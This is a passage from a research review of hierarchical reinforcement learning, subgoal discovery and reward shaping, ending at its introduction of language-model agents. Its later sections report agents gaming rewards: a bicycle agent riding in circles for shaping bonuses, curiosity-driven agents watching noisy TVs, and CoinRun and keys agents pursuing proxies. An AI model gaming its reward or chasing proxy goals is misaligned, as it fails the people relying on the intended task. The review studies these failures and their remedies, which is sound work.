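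Their remedy, OTA, treats n recorded actions as one option and updates the upper level's values across the whole option. In HIQL, every step that doesn't reach the goal gives a reward of −1, so the target for a state's value is −1 + γV(next state). OTA uses −1 + γV(state n steps later). With n = 15, a goal 1,500 steps away is only 100 updates away.

The table gives results for two ant mazes. The last column shows how often the later of two states, 25 steps apart on an expert's route, had the higher value.

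| Maze | Method | Success | Correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, noisy recordings | HIQL | 4% | 75% |
| | HIQL, weaker discounting | 3% | 76% |
| | OTA | 75% | 97% |
| Giant, short recordings | HIQL | 2% | 91% |
| | HIQL, weaker discounting | 0% | 79% |
| | OTA | 37% | 94% |

The middle row for each maze shows that a longer effective horizon alone does not explain OTA's advantage. OTA discounts once every n steps, so distant goals keep more of their value. Ahn and colleagues gave HIQL a discount factor with the same effect but kept its one-step updates, and it did no better. This supports the view that the number of updates matters.

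The order of the values can't be the whole explanation, though. In the giant maze, the ordering measure improved only from 91% to 94%, while success rose from 2% to 37%. The measure counts all reversals equally, and a few at critical junctions may cause most of the failures.

Very long options made the order of the values worse again, probably because they lose information about what lies in between. The gains were much smaller in tasks where a robot arm moves objects. With two cubes, for example, the increase was from 59% to 65%. These tasks are shorter than the largest mazes. OTA also adds a setting, n, that the researchers tuned for each task. Some of the values OTA learns are still in the wrong order.

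### Rewarding progress in a flat learner

Good intermediate states may help even if no upper level chooses them when the agent acts. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, tested this with a flat learner. In its training data, each step that doesn't reach the goal carries a penalty of 1. The method, RSIQL, removes that penalty if the state 25 steps later in the recording is estimated to be sufficiently closer to the goal. The estimate comes from a separate value function trained beforehand on the original rewards. Each update still covers only one step.

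Zhang compared four versions of the learner on two ant mazes and a kitchen task, with the same training and evaluation procedure for each.

| Steps whose cost the method cancels | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 38.8 |
| Random steps, as many as RSIQL selects | 38.8 |
| Every step with a recorded state 25 steps later | 41.9 |
| Steps that lead to enough progress | 72.6 |

More frequent reward therefore did little by itself, and nearly all the gain came from choosing the right steps. The method is not potential-based shaping, so it is not guaranteed to preserve the best policy. But Zhang scored all the agents on whether they completed the original task, so the higher scores reflect success at that task and not just the collection of altered rewards.

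The comparison with hierarchical learners is less clear. RSIQL scored 68.8 to HIQL's 39.2 in one very large ant maze, but 79.8 to HIQL's 86.1 in a smaller one. These HIQL scores come from an earlier paper rather than new runs. On a second set of tasks, RSIQL's success rate in a giant ant maze was 19.7%. Zhang lists HIQL's rate there as 16%, while Ahn and colleagues list it as 65%, and both cite the benchmark's official results. RSIQL either narrowly beats HIQL in that maze or falls far behind, depending on which figure is correct.

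RSIQL was also weaker in several mazes where the agent received only images. Zhang suggests that the value function tracks progress less accurately there.

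## Studies of automatic subgoal discovery

A subgoal helps a planner with a short lookahead if the planner can reach it and it lies on a good route to the goal. In the thirteen-cell corridor, every cell ahead of the agent is on the only route, so a program could space its subgoals evenly and do well. Most environments branch, so the program has to find out which states are worth reaching. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, covers many methods for finding them and points out that researchers still have no clear definition of good structure.

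### States that successful runs share

McGovern and Barto (2001) looked for states that an agent visits when it succeeds and misses when it fails. Their program works roughly as follows:

1. It records the states the agent visits on each run and labels the run a success or a failure.
2. It scores each state by how consistently the state appears in successful runs and not in failed ones.
3. It ignores states close to the start or the goal, since nearly every successful run contains them.
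4. If the same state keeps scoring highest, the program creates an option that ends there. The option can start in states the agent often visits shortly beforehand, and it learns its policy from a reward for arriving.

If the agent starts in one room and the goal is in the next, every successful run passes through the doorway, while a run that ends in the first room may never reach it. The doorway therefore scores highly. But the program can't score anything until the agent has succeeded a few times, and its scores apply to only one task. If the goal moves into the first room, the agent can reach it without using the doorway.

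### Betweenness

Şimşek and Barto (2008) proposed a criterion for choosing subgoals that depends on the layout of the environment instead of a particular goal. Their program treats states as points in a graph and connects two states if one action leads from one to the other. For every pair of states, it finds the shortest routes between them and calculates the fraction that pass through a given third state. The sum of these fractions over all pairs is that third state's betweenness. The program selects as subgoals the states that have higher betweenness than their neighbours.

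In a small example, a single doorway cell joins two 5-by-5 rooms. The rooms have 50 cells, which form 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 pairs. In 25 × 25 = 625 of these pairs, about 51%, the cells are in different rooms, so every route between them passes through the doorway.

| Cell | Betweenness |
|---|---|
| Doorway, in the middle of the wall | 625 |
| The cell on either side of the doorway | about 646 |
| A corner far from the doorway | about 2.7 |

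The two cells beside the doorway score slightly higher than the doorway because they also lie on routes that end in the doorway and on some routes within their own room. A program that selects local peaks would therefore choose these two cells. This makes little difference in practice, since an agent heading for the cell in the other room has to cross the doorway anyway.

Betweenness can be calculated without a reward, and the same subgoals serve many goals. People seem to use a similar rule when they choose subgoals on small maps. However, the program needs a map before it can count routes, and the number of pairs it has to compare grows with the square of the number of states.

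### Directions from the graph Laplacian

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017) used the same kind of map to find directions of travel, which they took from the eigenvectors of its graph Laplacian. This matrix has each state's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of connected states. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every state. The eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues change slowly between neighbouring states, so they describe the map's large-scale layout.

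If the agent can move both ways between all neighbouring cells in the corridor, the first eigenvector that isn't constant assigns cell k the number cos(π(k + ½)/13). This falls from 0.99 in cell 0 to 0 in cell 6 and −0.99 in cell 12. The program turns the eigenvector into an option by rewarding each move with the change in this number. Under the resulting policy, the agent walks to cell 0 and stops there, because no further move increases the number. Reversing the sign gives an option that takes the agent to cell 12. The next eigenvector is high at both ends and lowest in the middle, so it gives one option for walking to the nearer end and another for walking to cell 6.

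In the two rooms, the slowest-changing eigenvector is positive in one room and negative in the other, and its extremes lie away from the door. The options derived from it therefore carry the agent through the doorway without stopping. That suits exploration, where the agent benefits from travelling far, but a planner with a short lookahead might need a stopping place on the way. *Finding Options that Minimize Planning Time* (Jinnai, Abel and colleagues, 2018) notes that options that are useful for learning may not be useful for planning, and vice versa.

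### Learning options from the task's reward

*The Option-Critic Architecture* (Bacon, Harb and Precup, 2017) describes an agent that has no separate criterion for subgoals. The agent has a fixed number of options and adjusts their policies and stopping rules together to increase the task's return. If stopping in a certain place is useful, the agent should learn to stop there.

Learned options tend to shrink to single steps because of how the stopping rule is updated. In each state, the agent compares the value of continuing its current option with the value of choosing again, and it raises the probability of stopping if continuing is worse. Suppose option A is worth 5.0 in some state and option B is worth 4.8. If the upper level always picks the best option, choosing again is worth 5.0, so continuing with B is 0.2 worse and continuing with A is exactly as good. Since continuing can never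 be better than choosing the best option, updates based on accurate values can raise the stopping probability but never lower it.

A common remedy is to penalize the agent for switching options. With a penalty of 0.1, continuing with A is now 0.1 better than choosing again, while continuing with B is 0.1 worse, so the agent learns to stay with A and leave B. With a penalty of 0.5, continuing is better in both cases, so the agent learns to run one option for the whole episode. The task's reward alone doesn't prevent this, because a single option can contain the best policy for the whole task.

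*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) starts with a sequence model already trained to predict an agent's behaviour step by step. A second network learns to steer the model's internal activations. Each steering signal produces a series of purposeful actions and has a learned stopping rule. Reinforcement learning then chooses among these signals instead of single actions, which allowed it to learn some sparse-reward tasks on which ordinary fine-tuning failed. The tasks were built from subtasks, so the experiment shows that the method can recover subtask structure where it exists.

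### The best set is hard to find

Jinnai and colleagues define a good set of options as the smallest one that keeps planning time below a given limit. They measure planning time by the number of value-iteration sweeps needed before every state's value is accurate. They mainly consider options that start in one state and end in one other state.

Without such options, value in the corridor moves back one cell per sweep, so cell 0 is correct after 12 sweeps. An option from cell 5 to cell 12 gives cell 5 its correct value in the first sweep, so cell 0 is correct after six.

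| Options added, all ending in cell 12 | Sweeps until every value is correct |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| From cell 5 | 6 |
| From cells 3 and 7 | 4 |
| From cells 2, 5 and 8 | 3 |

The best positions are easy to work out in a corridor, but the general problem is NP-hard, meaning no algorithm can solve every case in time that grows only polynomially with its size, unless P = NP. The proof uses the set-cover problem, which asks for the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. Each option brings certain states within the limit on sweeps, so choosing options amounts to choosing sets that cover all the states.

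Finding a set of options close to the smallest one is also hard. If actions have deterministic outcomes, an algorithm can find a set that is larger than the smallest by at most a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of states. If outcomes are random, then under a standard assumption about computation, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much smaller set than one containing every candidate option.

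These results concern worst cases, and a useful set may be much easier to find than the best one. According to *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, in simple experiments the approximate options sped up planning almost as much as the best ones. But the approximation algorithms take more computation than solving the task directly, so Jinnai and colleagues recommend them as a standard for judging faster methods, such as those based on betweenness or the Laplacian. Their measure leaves out the computation needed to work out where each option leads. For example, an option from cell 5 to cell 12 saves six sweeps only if the planner already has a route from cell 5 to the reward.

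### When the effort can pay off

In *On Efficiency in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Wen, Precup and colleagues (2020) described environments in which a hierarchy reduces the total work. These environments divide into small parts that have few exits, and many of the parts are copies of one another.

In a building with 100 identical rooms of 25 cells each, a flat learner has 2,500 cells to learn about. A hierarchical learner can learn once how to get from any of the 25 cells to each door, reuse this in every room, and plan only over the doors. If the rooms were all different, it would have to learn each one separately. If it could leave a room from any cell, it would have to plan over almost as many places as the flat learner.

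The proofs by Wen and colleagues assume that the agent knows how the environment divides into parts. They show when a good division helps, but an agent without one still has to find it.

### Subgoals in the wrong place

To measure how much placement matters, Lo, Roice and colleagues (2024), in *Goal-Space Planning with Subgoal Models*, chose the subgoals themselves and varied their positions. Their agent uses them in four steps:

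1. For each state and each nearby subgoal, it learns how much reward it collects on the way and the discounted probability of arriving.
2. It runs value iteration over the subgoals alone, so each update covers the whole distance from one subgoal to the next.
3. It estimates the value of an ordinary state by finding the best combination of the reward on the way to a nearby subgoal and that subgoal's discounted value.
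4. It uses these estimates as the potential for shaping the rewards of an ordinary temporal-difference learner.

In a grid of four rooms, with subgoals in the four doorways and at the goal, this agent found the shortest route much faster than the same learner without subgoals.

Lo and colleagues then used a version with two routes to the goal, one slightly longer than the other. When the subgoals lay only on the longer route, the agent settled on that route and never switched to the shorter one. The subgoal values accounted only for trips between subgoals, which made one doorway look much further from the goal than it was. The shaping bonus therefore steered the agent towards the longer route early on, and the agent explored too little to correct the mistake.

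In the main experiment, a pool of lava appeared on the shorter route after the agent had learned that route, and each step in the lava gave a reward of −20. Over 200 runs, the agent switched to the longer route fastest when there were subgoals on both routes or only on the longer one, and slowest when there were none near either route. Placing subgoals only on the longer route therefore helped once the lava appeared, although it had prevented the agent from learning the best route in the original grid.

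Subgoal values also caused problems when the agent used a neural network to control a ball among obstacles. The shaping bonus was occasionally ten times the task's reward, and the agent learned a poor policy until the researchers limited or scaled down the bonus. It also learned a poor policy when its models of the trips to subgoals were inaccurate, as they were after two rounds of model training. After four rounds, it reached the goal about ten times faster.

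### Choosing subgoals from robot videos

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dream What I Can*, tested three criteria for choosing subgoals from videos of a robot at work. Their system, DreamCan, selects a few frames from each video and trains a video model to predict such frames for a new scene. A second network then moves the robot towards them. The system scores the frames in three ways:

- **Reachability** estimates how quickly and reliably the robot can get from one frame to another.
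- **Utility** estimates how much of the task is complete in a frame.
- **Spacing** penalises uneven gaps between frames.

Reachability is the average of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps to the target and γ = 0.95. A target that the robot always reaches in four steps scores 0.95⁴, or about 0.81. The program penalizes each trip by the negative logarithm of its score. It then searches all permitted selections for the one with the lowest total penalty, with a bonus for the utility of the last chosen frame.

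The ablation, which leaves out one or more criteria at a time, used LIBERO-Long, a set of long simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Criteria used | Success |
|---|---|
| Spacing | 81.8% |
| Reachability and spacing | 74.2% |
| Utility and spacing | 78.0% |
| Reachability and utility | 83.8% |
| All three | 91.2% |

A similar system with evenly spaced frames reached 82.4%, and a robot policy without subgoals reached 79.2%. Adding only reachability or only utility to spacing therefore made results worse, and the large gain came only from adding both.

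Reachability alone isn't enough for choosing subgoals, partly because of the logarithm. On a direct route where every outcome is certain, the cost of a trip is its number of steps times 0.051. In the corridor, the cost of going from cell 0 to cell 8 is therefore 0.41 whether the subgoal is cell 4 or cell 1, although a planner with a lookahead of 4 can use only cell 4. The spacing term favours cell 4, and the utility term moves the last subgoal towards the end of the task.

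Reachability matters more when a demonstration contains mistakes. In one recording, the robot picked up a nut, dropped it, and picked it up again 107 steps after the first grasp. A score based only on elapsed time would be 0.004 for reaching the second grasp from the first. The learned score was 0.80 because the two scenes are nearly the same. The program can therefore skip the failed attempt, whereas evenly spaced subgoals might include it.

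Gao and colleagues ran 20 trials per task on a real two-armed robot. DreamCan folded a box in 40% of attempts, packed a box with new combinations of objects in 65%, and arranged cubes in a line in 55%. With evenly spaced subgoals, the rates were 10%, 20% and 25%. These gains are large, but they are relative to a simple rule, and the ablation covers only one benchmark.

### Unreliable subgoals near bottlenecks

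A doorway can have high betweenness even if the robot often hits the frame going through it. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) argues that an upper level should prefer subgoals with predictable results. If the lower level often gets stuck in a narrow doorway but reliably reaches a nearby junction, the junction may be the better choice.

Their method trains a network to predict where the lower level will be ten steps after it receives a subgoal. The network outputs several possible end points, each with a probability and a spread, so it can represent both outcomes when a push might either clear the way or jam a block. The upper level receives a larger penalty when the predicted results are more widely scattered.

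Srivastava and Jerath compared S3 with HIRO and with HRAC, a hierarchical learner that restricts the upper level to nearby subgoals. All three controlled a simulated four-legged robot for 5 million steps, with five training runs each. The table gives mean success rates and standard errors.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block into a gap and cross it | 37.4% ± 5.4 | 5.9% ± 5.9 | 0% |
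| Push a block out of the way | 18.6% ± 10.7 | 13.4% ± 10.1 | 18.0% ± 18.0 |
| Walk through a maze | 82.7% ± 2.4 | 79.0% ± 6.7 | 83.2% ± 3.9 |

Only the first result is a clear improvement, since the differences in the other two tasks are well within the margin of error. In the first task, a small error can leave the block in the wrong place and make the goal unreachable, so predictability should matter most there.

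Predictability is itself a proxy for usefulness, and a robot that stands still is highly predictable. In an example from the block-pushing task, the predicted end points gathered around the subgoal as training went on, so the robot had not simply learned to stay put. The penalty for unpredictability still has to be small compared with the task's reward. Otherwise, an agent will never leave a room whose only exit is a risky doorway.

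### Subgoals that the agent cannot reach

Planners that generate their own subgoals can propose impossible ones. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) studies this in a grid game in which the agent must find a sword and a shield before it fights a monster. Some proposed states can never occur, such as a grid with no agent in it. Others can occur in the game but can't be reached from the agent's current state. For example, the agent can't put the sword down, so once it has the sword, it can't return to a state in which it doesn't.

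The second kind is harder to detect, because the state looks normal and the agent may have seen it in another run. If the value function rates such a state highly and the planner treats it as reachable, the plan depends on an impossible step.

Zhao and colleagues add an evaluator that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach a proposed target. In an update similar to temporal-difference learning, the estimate for the current state moves towards 1 plus the estimate for the next state. The estimate is zero on arrival and infinite if the episode ends elsewhere. For an impossible target, the estimate never reaches zero, so each update raises it. The evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps, so the planner can reject any target that the agent is unlikely to reach within the step limit.

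An evaluator's training examples matter as much as its update rule. A common way to train goal-seeking agents is to treat states they have already reached as if those had been their goals. An evaluator that learns only from these examples is never trained on impossible targets and may wrongly rate one as close. Zhao and colleagues therefore also train the evaluator on targets from the planner's generator and on states from other runs. In their experiments, agents with the evaluator pursued fewer impossible targets and performed better. Generating and rejecting bad proposals still takes time.

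*Consciousness-Inspired Spatio-Temporal Abstraction for Better Generalization* (Zhao, Alver and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier planner, Skipper, that uses a related safeguard. A generative model proposes a set of checkpoints, and other networks estimate the distance and reward between each pair. The planner removes distant connections and unneeded checkpoints, then finds a route through the rest. The distance estimates are also trained on targets that don't occur in the agent's experience.

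*Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (Bagaria, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) starts with a very large list of candidate goals, such as every word that might appear in the messages of the dungeon game NetHack. The program removes candidates that the agent has never observed or that seem out of reach. It also removes events the agent can't influence. To find these, it compares a policy that seeks the event with one that avoids it, and checks whether both encounter it equally often, as they would with sunny weather.

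### Long-range values are still needed

To judge how much a subgoal helps, a program needs information about what lies beyond it, which is the same long-range information that the planner lacked. The approximation algorithms by Jinnai and colleagues are the most direct example, since they take more computation than solving the task. The hierarchical learner HIQL had the same problem in practice, when unreliable long-range values led its upper level to choose bad subgoals.

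Betweenness and the Laplacian can identify subgoals without values, but they require a map of the environment. In a large environment, building that map may take as much exploration as finding the reward. DreamCan estimates progress using videos of successful demonstrations, which already contain a solution to the task.

The problem is less severe when the agent can reuse subgoals many times. An agent that travels between many cells in the two rooms can learn about the doorway once and use it on about half of its trips. It also helps to estimate whether a subgoal is reachable separately from how valuable it is. An agent can learn whether it can get from cell 4 to cell 8 in four moves without knowing where the reward is. It still needs some longer-range information to decide whether cell 8 is worth reaching.

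Bagaria and colleagues use estimates of reachability that are inaccurate but take little computation. Rough estimates are enough because the program uses them only to discard some of the hopeless candidate goals. It then rates each remaining goal by the average reward that has accompanied it plus a novelty bonus of 1/√N, where N is the number of times the agent has achieved the goal. The bonus is 1 for a goal achieved once and 0.1 for a goal achieved 100 times. Until the agent finds its first reward, novelty alone determines the ratings, so a goal can rank highly without leading anywhere useful.

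## Tests of whether a learned subgoal outlives its purpose

An agent may keep pursuing an intermediate state after that state has stopped leading to reward. To test for this, researchers train an agent in an environment where some object or place reliably leads to reward. They then change the environment so that the object or place no longer leads to reward, and observe what the agent pursues, usually without letting it learn any further.

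If the agent can no longer act competently after the change, the test shows only that its skills didn't carry over. The test is more informative if the agent still avoids obstacles and finds its way but heads for the wrong thing. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call this goal misgeneralization and were the first to demonstrate it in agents controlled by neural networks. Their definition also requires the agent to earn a low reward in the changed environment. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the 2021 paper never formally defines "low".

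### Collecting keys that open nothing

In one task, the agent moves through a maze that contains keys and locked chests. Opening a chest uses up one key and earns a reward, while picking up a key earns nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. The test mazes reversed this ratio, so half of the keys were useless.

The agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest. In a maze with three chests and six keys, that means three unnecessary trips. Sometimes the agent also tried to reach the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode there instead of opening the remaining chests.

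Langosco and colleagues report the harm only as a much lower average reward than in training, and the two kinds of maze may also differ in how much reward is available. At the discount factor they used, 0.999, a wasted trip of 100 steps reduces the value of any chest the agent opens afterwards by about 10%. An agent that gets stuck on the displayed keys never opens the remaining chests.

Collecting keys is a true subgoal, because the agent can't open a chest without one. In the test mazes, the agent still needs some keys, but it should stop collecting them once it has enough for the remaining chests. It had no reason to learn when to stop in the training mazes. Keys also turn up more often than rewards, which may have made "collect keys" easier to learn than "open chests".

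### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right end. When Langosco and colleagues moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

The coin happened to be at the end of the level, but reaching the end did nothing to help the agent get the coin, so the end was only a correlate and never a subgoal.

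Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun* and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a script that randomly moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%, because the coin often lay in its path. The researchers attribute the small difference to the trained agent's skill at avoiding obstacles. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

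The original study also looked at the agent's critic, the part that estimates values during training. The critic gave much higher values to scenes at the end of a level than to earlier ones, and a visible coin made no detectable difference. When the researchers made the end wall passable, the agent ran through it in all 114 cases, although the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall. So the part of the agent that chose actions had learned to go right, not to reach the wall that the critic had learned to favour.

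These agents chose their actions directly, without simulating the future. A planner that used this critic for its leaf values would probably head for the wall and stop there. It could still collect a coin within its lookahead if its model predicted the reward, but it would have no reason to approach a coin further away.

### How long a learned value lasts

The agents in both tasks had stopped learning before the test, so nothing could correct them. Continued learning removes the value of a state that no longer leads to reward, but it can take a long time. Suppose the corridor agent has learned the correct values at γ = 0.9, and someone then removes the reward from cell 12. The table shows what happens if the agent keeps walking the full length of the corridor and updates its values by one-step temporal-difference learning with a learning rate of 0.1.

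| Walks without reward | Value of cell 11 | Value of cell 8 | Value of cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.729 | 0.478 |
| 20 | 0.122 | 0.632 | 0.478 |
| 40 | 0.015 | 0.308 | 0.458 |
| 100 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.099 |

The correction moves back one cell at a time, just as the value did when the agent learned it. After 40 walks, cell 11 has lost almost all its value, while cell 4 has lost only 4%. The subgoals furthest from the reward therefore outlive their purpose longest, even in an agent that is still learning. An agent free to follow these values would stop making the full walk, which would change the numbers.

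In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to find one object in a maze, such as a red diamond. They then trained most of the agents to find a different object, such as a black cross, and finally let them choose between pairs of objects. The retrained agents still favoured the colour and shape of the first object, even when the second object shared neither.

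This doesn't show that the old values resist correction, because in these runs each maze in the second stage contained only the new object. An agent trained on red diamonds and then on black crosses never had a chance to learn that red diamonds no longer gave reward. When the two objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for it and the agent learned less about the new feature, so an old value can also slow the learning of a new one.

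### Proxies written into the reward

Continued learning can't remove a proxy if the designer rewards it directly. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a distant goal. At first they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles.

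One lap of a circle 20 metres across brings the bicycle about 20 metres closer to the goal and then takes it 20 metres away again. The agent received a bonus for moving closer and no penalty for moving away, so it gained reward on every lap. The bicycle agent scored well on the reward it was trained with, whereas the CoinRun agent scored poorly on its own training reward once the coin had moved.

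Curiosity bonuses can fail even though they usually shrink as the agent learns. One common bonus rewards the agent for observations it predicts badly. In a quiet room, the predictions soon improve and the bonus disappears. But if a television shows one of ten pictures at random, even the best prediction is wrong nine times out of ten, so the agent can earn the bonus forever by watching. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Rewarding accurate predictions has the opposite problem, since an agent can earn that reward by staring at a blank wall.

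*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards. Agents that received a bonus for unfamiliar situations tended to seek out risky ones, a habit known as "dancing with skulls".

### Bonuses that run out

Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2025), in *BAMDP Shaping*, prove that a bonus is harmless in the long run if it equals γ times the new potential, minus the old one, and the potential has an upper limit and never decreases. This is the form of potential-based shaping, but the potential may depend on everything the agent has experienced in training.

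As with ordinary potential-based shaping, only the final potential of an episode can favour one policy over another. The potential never falls and can't rise forever, so at some point in training, policies can no longer raise it by more than a tiny amount. From then on, the policy that maximises the combined reward is also very close to the best one for the real reward.

In one simple test, an agent chooses among 100 levers, one of which pays 10 per pull. The potential is the number of different levers the agent has tried, and the bonus for each pull is γ times the new potential minus the old one. With γ = 0.9 and 40 levers tried, pulling a new lever gives a bonus of 0.9 × 41 − 40 = −3.1, while repeating an old one gives 0.9 × 40 − 40 = −4, so the bonus favours exploration. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gives −10, and the bonus no longer favours any lever. Agents with this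 bonus tried more levers early on and still settled on the one that paid. Agents given a bonus for varied recent choices instead alternated between the paying lever and the others.

In Mountain Car, a car in a valley must first back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. Lidayan and colleagues compared three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- A direct reward for distance helped the car get further up early in training, but the agent then learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it ended the episode and the bonuses.
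- Potential-based shaping with the current distance did not create this problem, but it didn't speed up learning either. The car lost the bonus each time it rolled back.
- Shaping based on a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far helped the agent reach the goal sooner, without teaching it to avoid the goal.

The same conditions suggest a remedy for the noisy TV problem. The designer can reward the agent for beating its model's previous best accuracy on a fixed set of examples. Watching random pictures can't raise that accuracy indefinitely.

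Once the potential stops rising, such a bonus is the same for every simulated path of the same length. It therefore can't trap a planner with a short lookahead, as the repeatable bonus in cell 4 did, but it can't break ties between actions either. By then the planner needs learned values that lead it to the real reward.

### Bonuses in a harder game

Guarantees about the best policy don't ensure that an agent learns well. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, Forbes and colleagues tested several ways of making a curiosity bonus harmless. The earlier methods all did worse than the uncorrected bonus.

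One of those methods gives the bonus during an episode and subtracts it all at the end. Because of discounting, the final penalty has to be much larger than the bonuses it cancels. With γ = 0.99 and an episode of 1,000 steps, bonuses with a total discounted value of 1 at the start require a penalty of about 23,000 on the last step. Agents trained this way never received any real reward. Another method gradually reduced the bonus to zero by the middle of training. Those agents did well at first, then got rapidly worse as the bonus disappeared and never recovered.

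Forbes and colleagues propose ADOPS, a method that keeps the bonus but corrects it when it would change which actions look best. Suppose the agent expects a real return of 5 from its current policy and 4 from another action. A bonus of 2 would make that action look better than the current policy, so ADOPS cuts the bonus to just under 1. If there are no other bonuses, the action then still looks slightly worse.

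A version that phased in these corrections during training earned more real reward than the uncorrected bonus (p = 0.038, 20 runs each), though the result comes from one game. The proof assumes accurate value estimates, which agents often lack early in training, so the researchers tried phasing the corrections in.

### Training on levels that separate the goals

If the reward is correct but the agent learns a proxy, the obvious remedy is to include training levels where the two differ. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to learn to find them anywhere.

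Other tasks need more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Varying the cheese's position over a larger area during training helped, but the agent still relied partly on location until the area was quite large.

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues explain why including a few training levels that distinguish the proxy from the real goal may not be enough to prevent a policy from pursuing the proxy. Suppose the two goals require different behavior in 1% of training levels, and pursuing the proxy loses at most 1 unit of reward in each. The average loss in training is then at most 0.01. If training stops at any policy whose average reward is within 0.01 of the best, it may stop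 at one that pursues the proxy. That policy could lose up to 1 unit in every level after training if the two goals always require different behavior there.

They measured how many separating levels ordinary training needs in three grid worlds, including a new version of the keys task. In that version, the usual training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests.

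| Task | Share of separating levels needed |
|---|---|
| Cheese usually in a corner | about 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | about 10% |

Their alternative is to train on the levels where the agent has the most regret, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. An agent that pursues the proxy has high regret where the proxy fails, so training focuses on those levels. Choosing the levels with the lowest return could fill training with unsolvable mazes, from which no agent can learn. The researchers prove that a policy whose greatest regret is close to the minimum also performs well under any change in the mix of levels. The guarantee covers only the levels available for training and requires the reward to be correct in all of them.

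In the corner task, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels were separating levels. The strongest version remained robust in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001%. But it calculated the best possible return using a program written for each task, and such a program isn't available in most real environments.

A more realistic version estimates the best possible return from the highest return the agent has achieved. In the keys task, this version did worse than ordinary training when combined with the most flexible way of choosing levels. It works worst on levels where the agent has never done well, because it underestimates regret there. Suppose an agent could open three chests in a level but has never opened more than one. If it opens one again, its estimated regret is zero although its true regret is two chests, so training skips a level it should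 have used.

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the goal without rewards from the new levels. Their agent compared images from the changed levels with its training data and produced two possible goals, getting the coin and going right. After a person chose the coin goal, the agent trained on its own estimate of that goal and got the coin in 71.70% of levels. Without the person's choice, it pursued both goals and got the coin in 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues call the problem solved, but even with the person's choice the agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and their algorithm is proprietary.

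*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that the evaluators some planners use to reject unreachable targets also reduce goal misgeneralization. But a surplus key is easy to reach, so rejecting it requires estimating whether it is still useful.

### Goals or habits

These agents may have no goals at all. The CoinRun agent may simply have a habit of moving right, and its run through the passable wall fits such a habit at least as well as it fits a goal of reaching the end. The maze agent's behaviour is harder to explain as a habit, because it had to find a different route to the corner in each new maze.

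Langosco and colleagues tested a statistical method for judging whether an agent's route through a grid is goal-directed. The method compares how well the route fits an agent heading for some square with how well it fits an agent following a fixed rule that depends only on what is directly in front of it. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a route to the wrong square was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a route that was mostly random.

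However, the researchers constructed these routes rather than taking them from the trained agents. The fixed rules were also very simple. A more complicated rule, such as "turn towards any visible key", could produce the same routes as a goal would, making the comparison much closer.

Consistent choices provide some further evidence. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a single score and used the scores to predict which of two objects the agent would reach more often. The predictions were right for 89.73% of held-out pairs. An agent with goals should be this consistent, but so should an agent that approaches crosses out of habit.

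Researchers can also examine the agent's internal representations. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) decodes an agent's internal map of a grid and checks whether its actions make sense given that map. An agent that walks into a dead end may still be pursuing a goal if its map wrongly shows a way through.

Psychologists have a more direct test for animals. They teach a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unappealing in a separate session, and then see whether the rat still presses. If it does, they call the pressing a habit. Researchers could test a planner in the keys task similarly by setting the reward for chests to zero in its model, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether it still collects keys. If it stopped, it had been collecting them for the chests. If it continued, the likely reason would be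 that the value stored for keys at the leaves no longer depends on what the keys are for. None of these studies ran that test, and the agents in CoinRun and the original keys task had no model to edit.

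## Language-model agents trained with intermediate rewards

A language-model agent writes actions, such as search queries, clicks or shell commands. A program carries them out and adds the results to the model's input. One task can take dozens or hundreds of these steps, and training often rewards only the final answer.

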